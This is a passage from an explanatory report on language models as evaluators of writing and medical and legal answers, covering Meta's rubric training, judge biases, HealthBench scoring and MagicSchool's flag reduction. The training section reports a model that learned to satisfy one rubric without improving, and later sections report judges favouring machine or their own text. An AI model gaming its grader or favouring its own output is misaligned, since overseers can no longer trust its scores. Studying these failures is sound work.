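Li and colleagues ran seven rounds on eight papers and checked the results on five others. On those five, the expert sections began 4.2 points behind the machine sections, moved ahead in the fourth round and led by as much as 2.76 points. Most of the change came from lower marks for the machine sections, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the expert sections rose only from 3.4 to 5.0, half the available points. The new rubrics therefore seem to work better for penalising machine habits than for recognising good writing.

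The best meta-prompt gives the most weight to whether a section serves only its own purpose. It rewards omissions and penalises a related-work section that mentions the paper's own method. Some of its rules are doubtful. For instance, it discourages exact results in an abstract, though many good abstracts report their main numerical result.

A rubric that merely detected machine authorship would widen the gap just as well. The researchers told the model that rewrote the meta-prompt to avoid superficial signs of authorship, and one of their checks suggests that the rubric also measures quality. Human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the human paper was well written, by 0.95 when its writing was of medium quality and by 0.37 when it was poor. A rubric that detected only authorship should produce similar gaps for all three groups. However, Muse Spark 1.1 probably produced the quality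 ratings too, in which case this check also lacks human judgment.

A better rubric isn't enough if the evaluator is weak. Even with the improved rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, still scored machine-written stories and encyclopedia sections above the human ones. Three stronger evaluators scored the human texts higher.

### Training a writing model against the rubrics

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 561 papers to write better sections. The model wrote 16 versions of each missing section, a much larger Qwen model scored them with the rubrics, and training made the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring versions. After each round of training, they derived new rubrics that targeted the remaining differences between the model's writing and human writing. They used the first two sets of rubrics for training and kept the third for testing.

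GPT-5.6 judged the final test. The scores below are scaled so that the human originals receive 10 under each set of rubrics.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

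After one round, the model scored above the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell sharply on the second set and did not improve on the third, because it had learned to satisfy one rubric. The second round corrected this. The small model's score on the third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6, which brought it level with Claude Opus 5.5. This rise is the best evidence of a general improvement, because the model never trained on those rubrics.

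A rubric that scores experts above one model may still score another model above the experts. The researchers designed the second set of rubrics to separate human authors from the model after one round of training, and it did. But it placed eight of the ten models in the final comparison, including the untrained Qwen, above the human authors.

Li and colleagues applied the same method, with one round of training, to two other kinds of text. For continuations of novels by prize-winning authors, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next-best model's 6.8. For sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training.

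Training also gave the model's stories longer sentences and fewer, longer paragraphs. The trained model averaged 27 words per sentence, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the untrained model. When the researchers added a reward for staying close to the human author's sentence length, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. A reader would quickly notice that difference in sentence length, but the evaluator's score didn't reflect it, so it is better to measure countable features with a program.

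### The claim that the problem is solved

"Slop" is a common name for fluent but poor machine writing. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The human evidence for this claim consists of 38 judgments by the researchers. They preferred the trained model's version in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections written for their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of story continuations.

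These results are unlikely to be luck. With 16 wins out of 18, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 65% to 99%. The researchers also judged blind and, as the paper's authors, were well placed to judge its sections. But they had designed the method and knew that the untrained model tended to turn every section into a short version of the whole paper, so they may have recognised which model wrote each version.

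The larger weakness is that all 38 judgments compare the trained model with the same model before training. They show that it improved, but not that its writing matches an expert's or even a leading model's. The October paper is more cautious than the announcement. It describes the human studies as small and preliminary, and says that the rubrics may favour Meta's own model and do not fully capture expert quality. In a convincing test, outside experts would choose between the trained model's sections and the published ones without knowing which were which. They could also compare the published sections with those by Claude and GPT-5.6, which would show how many of the evaluators' first verdicts were wrong.

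### Length, order, formatting and self-preference

Meta's researchers controlled for length and order, two of the four best-known biases in judging style. Each of the four has its own partial remedy.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four evaluators compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The researchers then held every summary to 10% of its article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent drafts back for revision. The longer summary then won 57% of the decided pairs, and the average difference was about one word.

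Length limits work when the organisation controls the writing, but they are less useful for judging finished texts. A longer text is also sometimes better because it contains more. Length bias varies between evaluators too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five evaluators on answers padded to almost three times their original length. Three preferred the padded version, one was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, but they warn against assuming the same for other tasks. A company can test its evaluator for length bias by giving it padded copies of the company's own texts.

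Zarei and colleagues also showed evaluators each pair of equally long summaries in both orders and required them to choose one. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the steadiest evaluator and 53% for the least steady, DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would reverse 50%, but DeepSeek's verdicts weren't random. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek nearly always chose the first summary, the one next to the article, in the pairs where its verdict reversed.

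The usual remedy for order bias is to have the evaluator judge each pair in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, which doubles the number of evaluations. Zarei and colleagues also let the evaluators answer "equal" and made them consider each criterion before choosing. These changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. A verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four evaluators matched the correct answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, compared with 47–51% where it changed. Evaluators that score one text at a time, as Netflix's do, avoid this bias.

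Soumik gave evaluators pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five evaluators chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The evaluators were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Converting both texts to plain prose before judging removes the advantage of formatting, but not that of polished phrasing. It also removes lists that would help a reader follow instructions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that good presentation does not raise the score for accuracy. This protects accuracy scores better than tone scores, since an evaluator of tone has to respond to phrasing.

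**Self-preference.** An evaluator may favour its own writing or that of related models. It may also rank its own answers highly because they are good, so a fair test has to hold quality constant. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers by comparing the rank an evaluator gives its own answer with the ranks other models give the same answer. Every evaluator ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. Hiding the writers' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

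One possible reason is that an evaluator responds to familiar style, which remains when the name is removed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, took style out of the comparison by having models judge selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the evaluator's own, even if the label was false. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile, but it is not enough when evaluators judge prose.

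The other common remedy, using an evaluator from a different provider, would not have solved Meta's problem, because Claude and GPT-5.6 each preferred machine-written sections even when the other model had written them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise finds that evaluators favor machine text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Changing the evaluator can stop one model from gaining an advantage over another, but human writers may remain at a disadvantage to both. None of these remedies supplies subject knowledge that the evaluator lacks, a problem that matters more for medical or legal answers.

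### Judging stories by Reddit votes

Meta's method treats the expert text as the right answer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, EACL 2026) uses readers' votes instead. Its human-written stories come from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts and vote for the stories they like. Each test pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better.

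Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They kept only pairs in which each story had at least 10 votes, the two totals differed by at least 25%, and the winner was posted later, so it had not won by being online longer. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

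Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the evaluators that worked from a prompt alone, picking the winner in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and two small open models reached 58–60%. Guessing would give 50%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current evaluator could do.

Training on the older pairs raised accuracy to 78%, even with a model of only 8 billion parameters. The most accurate version scores each story separately, and training widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. A second version, which only names the better story, did about as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first. At Netflix, longer rationales had improved the scoring of tone. The source of the rationales may explain the difference. GPT-4.1 wrote the ones used in training here, and they may have had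 little to do with why Reddit users voted as they did.

The trained evaluator's advantage did not carry over well to other readers. The researchers generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 paid crowdworkers to compare the evaluator's highest-rated story with its lowest-rated one. The choice should have been easy, but the crowdworkers preferred the higher-rated story only 56.4% of the time. On five outside test sets, which mostly contain machine-written text and edits, the evaluator's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. It had learned which human-written stories Reddit users vote for, so a publisher with different readers would need to train it on those readers' choices or on its own editors' choices.

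## Health and legal answers: experts and evaluators judging the same texts

Unlike voting for a story, judging a health or legal answer takes professional knowledge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested how closely a language-model evaluator's choices match those of experts.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

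The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists read the pairs of answers in their own field. They chose the better answer overall and on each of two narrower criteria, and gave their reasons. GPT-4, acting as the evaluator, made the same comparisons.

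With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall choice 64% of the time and with the psychologists' 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised these figures to 68% and 64%, which the paper's abstract reports. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers pooled the ten experts' choices into one per question. In that case, the expert persona improved GPT-4's result by one question out of 25 in each field. Pooling would also make GPT-4 look better in the comparison with the experts, as merged labels did for Netflix's evaluators.

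The next table shows GPT-4's agreement with the experts by criterion, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the expert persona.

| Criterion | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% → 67% | 80% → 80% |
| Clarity | 55% → 60% | 70% → 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% → 80% | 64% → 73% |
| Educational context | 55% → 45% | 60% → 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% → 44% | 67% → 67% |
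| Overall preference | 64% → 68% | 60% → 64% |

Each narrower criterion applied to only about ten questions per field, so a ten-point change in agreement reflects about one question. Even the persona's apparent lowering of agreement on clarity in mental health comes from about three questions. These results are no good reason to use or avoid a persona. Narrower criteria didn't reliably improve agreement either. With the ordinary prompt, agreement in dietetics was lower on four of the five criteria than on overall preference.

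The experts' reasons are more informative. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. Another wanted an answer to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which cuts out most carbohydrates. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's reasons included no such criticisms and often just repeated details from the question or the answer. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The experts often preferred short answers, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information could needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

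GPT-4 gave its reasons only after it had chosen. It might have done better if it had reasoned first, as Netflix's evaluators do.

Szymanski and colleagues then recruited ten people without professional training for each field. GPT-4 agreed with their overall choices 80% of the time in both fields, and 76% when given the expert persona. The researchers suspect that this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. Lay people and GPT-4 may also both rely on how complete and fluent an answer looks. The paper reports the difference between lay people and experts as highly significant, but the counts by question are suggestive at most. GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 20 out of 25 questions in each field, and with experts on 16 in dietetics and 15 in mental health. Still, a health service that checks its evaluator against office staff or customers may find higher agreement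 than it would with its clinicians.

Newer evaluators match individual clinicians on some medical tasks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a comparison in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody seems to have repeated the study of dietitians and psychologists with current models, so it is unclear whether these models would detect the faults that GPT-4 missed.

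### How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test in which physicians state what an answer should contain before an evaluator judges it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians worked on the test, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make a model fail.

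The criteria for a conversation cover what a good answer includes and which mistakes it must avoid. Each carries between −10 and +10 points. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe the scoring, an evaluator decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program then calculates:

score = points of all criteria met / highest possible positive points

Suppose a man writes that his father's face has suddenly drooped on one side and his speech is slurred. He asks whether to let his father sleep it off. A chatbot replies, "This could be a stroke. Call an ambulance now, and give him an aspirin while you wait." The criteria might be as follows.

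| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the man to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells him to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses short, plain sentences | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer gets 7 of 20 points, or 0.35. Advising aspirin has a negative weight because aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Without that advice, the score would be 0.75.

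If the chatbot recommended aspirin but also told the man to note the time, it would score 0.60. This trade-off is acceptable in an average over thousands of conversations that is used to compare models, but not when a health service is deciding whether to send one particular answer. The service would do better to make the aspirin criterion an automatic fail, much as Netflix fails a synopsis for a single factual error.

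GPT-4.1 was the evaluator in the original HealthBench. Its task was easier than GPT-4's in the dietetics study. Checking whether an answer recommends aspirin doesn't require knowledge of what aspirin does to a stroke patient, because a physician has already put that knowledge into the criterion.

### How well GPT-4.1 and physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians decide whether answers met criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting data, which contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer, and most cases have verdicts from two physicians.

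The measure of agreement was macro F1. F1 is calculated separately for the verdicts "met" and "not met", and macro F1 is the average of the two. For "not met":

F1 = 2 × correct "not met" verdicts / (2 × correct "not met" verdicts + false alarms + misses)

Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so an evaluator that always chose "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

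GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians about as well as they matched each other.

That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. If every case had two physicians who chose "met" equally often, their kappa would be about 0.36, which is below the range usually called moderate. The check also covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, which are the distinctive part of HealthBench.

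Differences in general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly have helped. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Uncertain medical evidence barely raised the rate above that baseline, to 13.4%. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying missing facts could reduce disagreement, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Some physicians might change their own verdicts on a second reading, which could account for part of it, but nobody tested this.

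### Current evaluators on criteria for single conversations

In a newer study that includes the specific criteria, Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether an answer to each conversation met its criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of the criteria (kappa 0.51). A physician-led group then settled the disagreements, producing 997 final labels.

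The researchers tested nine evaluator set-ups against these labels. The set-ups' balanced F1, which also gives both verdicts equal weight, ranged from 0.795 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. All nine scored higher than the physicians did when compared with each other (0.756).

However, the evaluators were compared with settled labels, while each physician was compared with another physician's first verdict. Like Netflix's writers, the physicians would match a settled label more often than they matched each other. If the review didn't change the verdicts they shared, they would match it on about 88% of the criteria. Qwen's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85%. The best evaluator was therefore about as good as one physician, and the evidence doesn't show that it was better. That is still a clear advance on the dietetics study, though the task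 was different.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer test. Three senior physicians who did not write the rubric judge the same answers separately. Each physician's judgments are then compared with the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settles any disagreement between those two.

High agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion is right. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a criterion worth 9 points required Brazilian ambulance numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers to the Japanese translation. None met the translated criterion, but 48 met a version that required Japan's number, 119. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones.

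Other mistakes were in HealthBench from the start and made up more than a third of the problems the researchers corrected. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Another deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. An evaluator that applied this criterion perfectly would mark down a good answer, and a physician asked only whether the answer met the criterion would agree with the evaluator.

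### HealthBench Professional and recent scores

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for clinicians' own questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, it covers consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for a model's weaknesses. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

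The model's answers earned more of the points physicians had set. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the scoring adjusts for length, so length probably isn't the whole reason. But a higher score doesn't show that the model made fewer mistakes, since an error affects the score only if a criterion covers it.

Newer models have been tested on the Japanese adaptation, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest of 18 models at 0.627, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.613 and GPT-6.1-Sol at 0.574. Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those on the English original, because they corrected faulty criteria as well as adapting them to Japan.

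### A Polish legal exam with three answers

Evaluators can fail badly even with official marking criteria. Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 2.6) take this exam. The exam's own committee marked their answers out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o, the evaluator, then marked the same answers using the committee's criteria and an answer key.

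In the table, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| The ruling and its logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
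| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1's answer 51 points more than the committee did, and almost the whole gap came from the marks for the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. GPT-4o's mark for construction was lower than the committee's, and its mark for language was nearly the same. The committee found that the models misapplied provisions and sometimes cited ones that did not exist, and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case, although the judgments had looked legally sound to the committee at first glance.

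The study used three answers about the same case, one from each model, and one evaluator marked them with one prompt. Three answers cannot show how often evaluators and legal examiners disagree, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee also knew that machines had written the texts, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. Harsher marking could explain some lost points, but it hardly explains why the evaluator gave 28 out of 30 for provisions that the specialist committee thought worth nothing. The study is still good evidence that such a failure can happen.

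### Do specific criteria work better than overall preferences?

One explanation for these results is that experts help an evaluator most by writing down in advance what a particular answer must contain. An evaluator that has to match the experts' overall preference must supply the professional knowledge itself. The difference between GPT-4's 64% with dietitians and Qwen's roughly 85% with physicians fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the two studies are two years apart and differ in the models, the texts and the form of the verdict.

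Dividing an evaluation into criteria is clearly not enough. GPT-4o had eight official criteria in the Polish exam, but one of them was whether the judgment selected and interpreted the law correctly, which takes a lawyer's knowledge to assess. A more specific criterion, based on a mistake the committee found in Bielik's answer, might have been whether the judgment distinguishes the ban on adding documents to a bid from the question of whether the bid meets the requirements. An evaluator could check this much more easily.

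Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran a better-controlled test. Three evaluators used three kinds of rubric to score 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood in each pair. One rubric was the same for every question, another was adapted to the question but still general, and the third listed facts the answer should contain. The more specific the rubric, the better the scores separated correct answers from false ones. Specific rubrics also narrowed the gap between weak and strong evaluators, as one would expect if the criteria supply knowledge that weak evaluators lack.

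Much of the rubrics' success came from the facts in their criteria. The researchers measured success as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 means no ability to tell the answers apart. When they removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the result on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

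This supports using specific criteria, but not necessarily having experts write them. Models wrote the specific rubrics in this test, with access to background information about the correct answers. For the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 proposed the changes, and specialists accepted its version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The model mostly added detail, while physicians removed duplicates, split criteria that combined several demands and changed the point values. Experts may therefore be able to start from a model's draft, as long as they decide what matters and how much. But GPT-5.5 was adapting criteria that other physicians had written, which is easier than writing new ones.

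None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. A direct test would have one group of dietitians choose between pairs of answers and also write criteria for new questions. One evaluator would learn from their choices and another would use their criteria. Both evaluators and a separate group of dietitians would then judge the same new answers.

Specific criteria also take a lot of work to write. HealthBench used about ten for each conversation, and a service that receives thousands of new questions a day cannot have a physician write ten for each before it replies. The method suits a fixed set of test questions, or questions that many people ask in nearly the same form. For other questions, experts can write criteria for a whole type, such as questions about possible strokes, but these will be less exact.

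### Mistakes that no criterion covers

Criteria written in advance can only cover what their writers thought of. A stroke can make swallowing dangerous, but if the chatbot in the stroke example also told the man to give his father soup, its score would stay at 0.35 because no criterion mentions food.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. Another model, which did not see the criteria, then inserted one error into each answer. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed drug conflicts and invented studies. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

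The most common result was no change in the answer's score. On HealthBench, the measure that counts ties as half was only 0.599. On HealthBench Professional it was close to 0.5, probably in part because that test has about two criteria per question, against more than eleven for the HealthBench questions. Neither type of criterion did well within HealthBench, though those written for a particular question did better than shared ones (0.61 against 0.54).

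Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. A physician can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but nobody can list every wrong number an answer might contain.

These results come from planted errors, which may differ from the ones models make on their own, and no one confirmed that the original answers were error-free. But the comparison is fair for the purpose here, because the two answers in each pair were otherwise nearly identical.

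The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each kind of error. This caught 91% of the invented studies but only 62% of the wrong treatments. It also led the evaluator to flag real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The second was to split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both answers the same score, this search flagged about 78% of the planted errors.

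It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a health service that sent every flagged answer to a clinician would send more than half of its ordinary answers.

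## MagicSchool: sending flagged classroom text to analysts without flooding them

In the health tests, a search for evidence flagged more than half of the unaltered answers. At that rate, a company that produces millions of texts a month would have more flags than people could read. MagicSchool, which makes lesson planners, chatbots and writing-feedback tools for schools, had a milder form of this problem with its 21 evaluators. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Russell describes how the company cut the flags to a number its analysts could read.

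### Who reads the flags

A separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time when a student enters something worrying. The evaluators judge the tools' replies later and cannot block them. Analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs a change, such as a new prompt or a software fix.

Each evaluator checks for one kind of failure and returns a pass or fail with a rationale. Four cover critical failures, such as mishandling a student in crisis or making false claims. Four cover tone and role, including excessive praise and chatbots that imitate human feelings. Seven cover teaching value, such as shallow explanations or language too hard for the student's grade. Six cover structure, such as text that breaks off. Many evaluators read only the reply, without the student's message or the earlier conversation.

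Over six months, the evaluators returned 140,000 fails in 2.5 million evaluations. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine every fail, and it confirmed only 6% of them. The second model could be wrong too, but so much disagreement suggests that most of the flags were worthless. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to find out that the product itself had not become worse.

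### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose one million messages contain 500 real failures. An evaluator catches all 500 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,500 messages, producing 19,990 false alarms. It classifies 98% of the messages correctly, but only 2.4% of its 20,490 flags are real failures, so an analyst has to read about 41 flags to find one. At two minutes a flag, reading them all would take one person about 17 working weeks.

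The next table changes the evaluator but keeps the same million messages.

| Failure recall | Good messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 19,990 | 2.4% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 1,999 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.05% | 500 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 500 | 44% |

When failures are this rare, precision depends mostly on how often the evaluator flags good texts. Missing a fifth of the failures barely lowers precision, so a company that judges its evaluators by precision alone will hardly notice if they start to miss more of them.

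False alarms also add up across evaluators, as they do across Netflix's separate checks. If 21 independent evaluators each wrongly flagged 2% of good messages, together they would flag 35% of them.

### Flagging a text only when every run fails it

MagicSchool's first remedy is to run the same model with the same rubric up to five times and flag a text only if it fails every run. The process stops as soon as the text passes a run, so most texts need only one. If a text fails a run and then passes a later one, it goes on a lower-priority list. This rule requires more agreement than Netflix's consensus scoring, which follows the majority.

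If a single run wrongly fails a good text 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, all three runs wrongly fail it only 0.1% of the time. The rule also misses few obvious failures. If each run catches such a failure 99% of the time, all three catch it 97% of the time. But if each run catches a subtle failure 60% of the time, all three catch it only 22% of the time.

In practice the runs were far from independent. When MagicSchool tried three runs instead of one on three of its critical evaluators, without changing their rubrics, the number of flags fell by only about 40% on average, whereas independent mistakes would have almost disappeared. Most of the flags evidently came from texts that the model failed every time. Real failures were rare among the flags overall, so few of those texts can have been real failures. The final system uses a single run for two of these three evaluators,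 the ones for discrimination and factual accuracy.

The unanimous-fail rule would be a mistake for an evaluator that flags too little. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a remedy opposite to MagicSchool's rule, a "minority veto", under which a few fails are enough to reject a text.

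### Choosing the model and softening the rubric

The team also chose a model for each evaluator. It chose the model and the number of runs together, because the best model often depended on how many runs were used. Twelve evaluators use Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which did best on many judgments of tone, writing and teaching. Eight use OpenAI's GPT-5.4, mostly for checklist-like tasks such as verifying mathematics, and one uses the smaller Haiku 4.5.

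The third remedy was to soften the rubrics in three ways:

- **Require a clear violation.** If the fault is a matter of judgment, the text passes. Ten evaluators use this rule.
- **Require the fault to dominate the reply.** A single instance is not enough. Six evaluators use this rule, none of them critical, which is sensible because one dangerous sentence can harm a student.
- **Judge the reply as a whole.** A single item on a checklist no longer produces a fail by itself. Eleven evaluators use this rule.

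Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a reply failed if it had three phrases of praise close together. The rubric also caught useful feedback, such as "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second", when the reply contained enough other praise. Under the new rubric, a reply fails only if the praise is obviously excessive on a first careful reading, includes at least five phrases and crowds out the teaching.

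Simplifying checklists is consistent with the health studies, where specific criteria helped, because the two systems combine criteria differently. HealthBench adds up points, so one wrong verdict changes the score slightly. In MagicSchool's old rubrics, any single item could fail the reply, so a longer checklist meant more false alarms.

Long lists of rules can also cause the opposite error. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that models become more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same reply against a full set of rules. Five more MagicSchool evaluators checked whole sets of instructions. They still flagged 2% to 21% of test texts after the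 changes, so the company left them out and plans a separate evaluator for each important instruction.

Judging by Russell's records, the rubric changes were probably the main cause of the improvement. The readability evaluator, for instance, uses a single run, so repetition can't explain why the share of test texts it flagged fell from 11.28% to zero. But softening a rubric also changes what counts as a failure, so a somewhat shallow explanation could fail under the old rubric and pass under the new one. Some of the "false alarms" may have been minor faults that the company no longer wanted flagged.

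### One test set for false alarms and one for obvious failures

The team needed to know whether the evaluators were raising fewer flags because they made fewer false alarms or because they were missing more real failures. Real failures were too rare in samples of actual messages for a useful test, so the team built two sets of invented cases.

The first set, the benchmark, has 2,482 difficult requests across MagicSchool's 12 main products, with replies by Sonnet 4.5. Nobody labelled the replies in advance, but most were meant to be acceptable, so the team treated a high flag rate as a sign of false alarms.

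Sonnet 4.5 therefore evaluates its own writing in 12 of the 21 evaluators. If it scores its own writing leniently, these evaluators may flag more in real traffic, where other models also write replies. Such leniency doesn't explain the improvement, since the old evaluators also used Sonnet 4.5.

The second set contains 570 egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the reply comments only on the essay. In another, a student asks why mitochondria are called the powerhouse of the cell, and the reply is little more than a statement that they make energy. People dropped the borderline cases and confirmed that each remaining failure was unambiguous.

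The team accepted a new configuration only if the critical evaluators caught all of their egregious cases and the other evaluators did not catch sharply fewer of theirs. Among the configurations that met these conditions, the team preferred the one with the fewest flags on the benchmark.

### What lies behind the rise to 49%

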